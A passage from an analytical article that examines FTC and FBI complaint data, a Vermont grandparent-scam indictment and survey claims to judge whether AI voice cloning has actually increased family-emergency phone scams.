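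Cloning is harder to prove in family cases. The Canadian scam that NPR described in 2023 was only an apparent cloning case, and nobody tested the audio from the calls that readers described to the FTC. To prove cloning, an investigator would need a recording of the call, the scammer's files or account with a cloning service, or a confession. Without one of these, the main evidence is the victim's memory of a voice they heard for a few seconds while frightened.

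Prosecutors can also bring a grandparent-scam case without settling the question. In February 2025, a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over a scam that reached older people in more than 40 other states, according to the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). VTDigger's *More than 2 dozen Canadians charged in Vermont in grandparent scam* (2025) reports losses of more than $21 million and calls from centres around Montreal between summer 2021 and June 2024. A grand jury indicted seven more people in November 2025, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026).

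The 2025 charges concern fraud and money laundering, not the use of AI. Prosecutors can prove fraud by showing that callers lied to get money, however they imitated the grandson. Convictions would therefore not show whether anyone used a voice clone. The alleged calls also began well before the FTC's first voice-cloning alert in March 2023, so the scheme's size is not in itself evidence of AI use.

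### The FBI's AI figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. IC3 applies this label when the reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. A complaint about losing money to a fake "AI trading" program could qualify even if a human wrote every message.

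| Type of AI-related complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

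Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. The confidence and romance category, which includes grandparent scams and romance scams, accounts for 2%.

The breakdown is incomplete. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so the types should add up to the total, but the FBI's full list covers only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving out nearly 9,000 complaints. The figure of 626 may therefore be too low. Some cloned-voice calls may also be filed under another type. For instance, a fake kidnapping with a daughter's cloned voice and a ransom demand could plausibly be filed under extortion.

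The FBI gives one figure for grandparent or "distress" scams, losses of over $5 million in 2025, but it isn't clear whether this covers only AI-related complaints. The figure appears in the report's AI chapter, directly after a description of criminals cloning a loved one's voice, which suggests that it does. But the FBI uses phrases such as "involving AI" or "AI-nexus" when it reports losses for other crimes in the chapter and doesn't use them here, so the $5 million could cover every distress scam reported to IC3.

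If the amount covers only AI-related complaints, distress scams make up about 0.6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. If it covers all distress scams, the AI-related share is even smaller. Victims who didn't realise that a voice was cloned would be counted only in the second case.

Summaries for the public can give a different impression. AARP, for instance, accurately reports the $893 million total and the use of cloned voices in family emergencies alongside investment deepfakes, but a reader could reasonably assume that family calls make up a substantial share of that total.

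The FBI's figures do not establish a trend either. Its three-year tables for people aged 60 and over show 3,143 AI-related complaints in 2025 and asterisks for 2023 and 2024. According to a note, IC3 did not capture the label in those years, so the earlier counts are unknown. Even an increase in 2026 could reflect only greater awareness of voice cloning.

The closest series with figures for all three years is the whole confidence and romance category for people aged 60 and over. Complaints rose from 6,740 in 2023 to 7,626 in 2024 and 10,188 in 2025. Losses rose by half in 2025, to $584 million. But this age group's complaints of all kinds rose by 37% that year, slightly more than the 34% rise in this category, and its total losses also grew faster than the category's. The category therefore shows no unusual surge, although a change in grandparent scams could easily go unnoticed among the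 romance cases.

### Surveys and growth claims

A Fox 4 headline claimed that AI voice scams had surged by 241% since the pandemic. That figure can't come from the FTC's published categories, which don't identify AI, or from IC3's label, which has no earlier figures to use as a starting count. Without knowing who counted the scams and what they included, we can't treat the percentage as a measure of crime. It also doesn't show how many cases there were, since a rise from 10 to 34 would be about 240%.

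Surveys can reach people who never contact an agency, but they depend on respondents knowing whether a voice was cloned. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners mistook a third of real voices for AI, so some people who report a cloned call may have heard an ordinary impersonator. If a survey asks whether "you or someone you know" has received such a call, several relatives can describe the same incident. A survey that asks only about calls can't measure the rate of losses. A sponsor that sells fraud protection also has a commercial interest in a high number.

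### Why the FTC's count could be flat

The simplest explanation is that cloning had little effect on the number of reports through 2024. Nearly all the growth in reports came before the FTC's first alert. If cheap cloning had led to many new scams, reports should also have risen in 2023 and 2024.

But a flat count doesn't show what would have happened without cloning. Between 2022 and 2024, romance and tech support reports fell by more than family-and-friend reports did, so cloning could have kept the family-and-friend number up. But business and government imposter reports grew, and the published data don't show which of these scams family-and-friend scams would have tracked without cloning.

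Criminals may also have used clones in calls they would have made anyway. A scam call centre needs people to phone targets and couriers to collect the money, and cloning doesn't supply the couriers. The Justice Department charged 16 people over a grandparent scam run from the Dominican Republic, including five alleged couriers who picked up cash in New Jersey, New York and elsewhere. If the number of callers and couriers limits a group's output, better voices would raise its success rate more than its number of calls. The FTC doesn't publish the yearly share of family-and-friend reports that include a loss, which would show whether this has happened.

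That limit may weaken as automation improves. Bhatti and colleagues describe research systems that connect a language model to speech synthesis and a phone line, so software can hold the whole conversation. A group using such a system could make many more calls without hiring more callers. The family-and-friend counts end in 2024, so they can't show whether this has happened since.

Losses could have grown while reports stayed level if scammers took more money per successful call. This can't be tested directly because the annual totals are missing. The rough estimate for 2025 is $100 million in combined losses from family-and-friend and tech support scams. By that estimate, family-and-friend losses could be well above the $41 million in the FTC's 2018 analysis, but not in the billions.

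Misclassification is a weaker explanation. A call that uses a clone of a grandson's voice belongs in the same subcategory as one from a person who sobs and pretends to be him, and calls involving a fake police officer could be filed under government imposters even before voice cloning. Misclassification would hide a rise only if the share of misfiled reports grew.

Victims' failure to recognise a cloned voice doesn't explain the flat total either. It would reduce the number of reports that mention AI, but a woman who thinks the caller imitated her grandson's voice without AI can still report the impersonation.

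A fall in other reports could, however, hide a rise in phone reports. If cloning had, hypothetically, doubled phone reports from roughly 5,100 in 2022 to 10,200 in 2024, all other family-and-friend reports would have had to fall by 25%, from 32,240 to 24,177, for the total to fall from 37,340 to the recorded 34,377. That is a large drop, but only slightly larger than the 23% drop in tech support reports over the same period. If phone reports had tripled, the others would have had to fall by 41%, which is harder to believe.

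The split is uncertain because some of the other 32,240 reports probably also involved calls. The number of phone reports could rise without more calls if more people answered the question about how they were contacted. The 5,100 figure was also counted before late reports raised the 2022 total.

### People who never report

The FTC estimates total fraud losses, including unreported ones, by making assumptions about how many victims report. Its upper estimate for 2024 implies that about 6% of the money lost to all types of fraud appears in reports.

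The Vermont case suggests that the gap for grandparent scams is also large. One network allegedly took $21 million over about three years, or roughly $7 million a year. The FTC recorded $11 million in losses from all family-and-friend scams reported as phone calls in 2022. One network is very unlikely to have taken nearly two-thirds of all the money lost this way, so many victims probably never reported to the FTC or didn't say how the scammer reached them.

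Under-reporting hides the true number of scams, but reports still show the trend if the reporting rate stays the same. If one victim in ten reports every year, a doubling of scams doubles the reports. The trend becomes misleading only when the rate changes. For example, if scams rose by a quarter, from 350,000 to 437,500, while the reporting rate fell from 10% to 8%, the number of reports would stay at 35,000.

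It isn't clear whether the share of these scams that gets reported has risen or fallen. Publicity about voice cloning may have encouraged people to report, in which case the number of scams could have fallen even if the number of reports stayed flat. Convincing clones could have the opposite effect, because someone who recognises a clumsy impersonation may report it, while someone who has lost $9,000 may be too ashamed to tell anyone.
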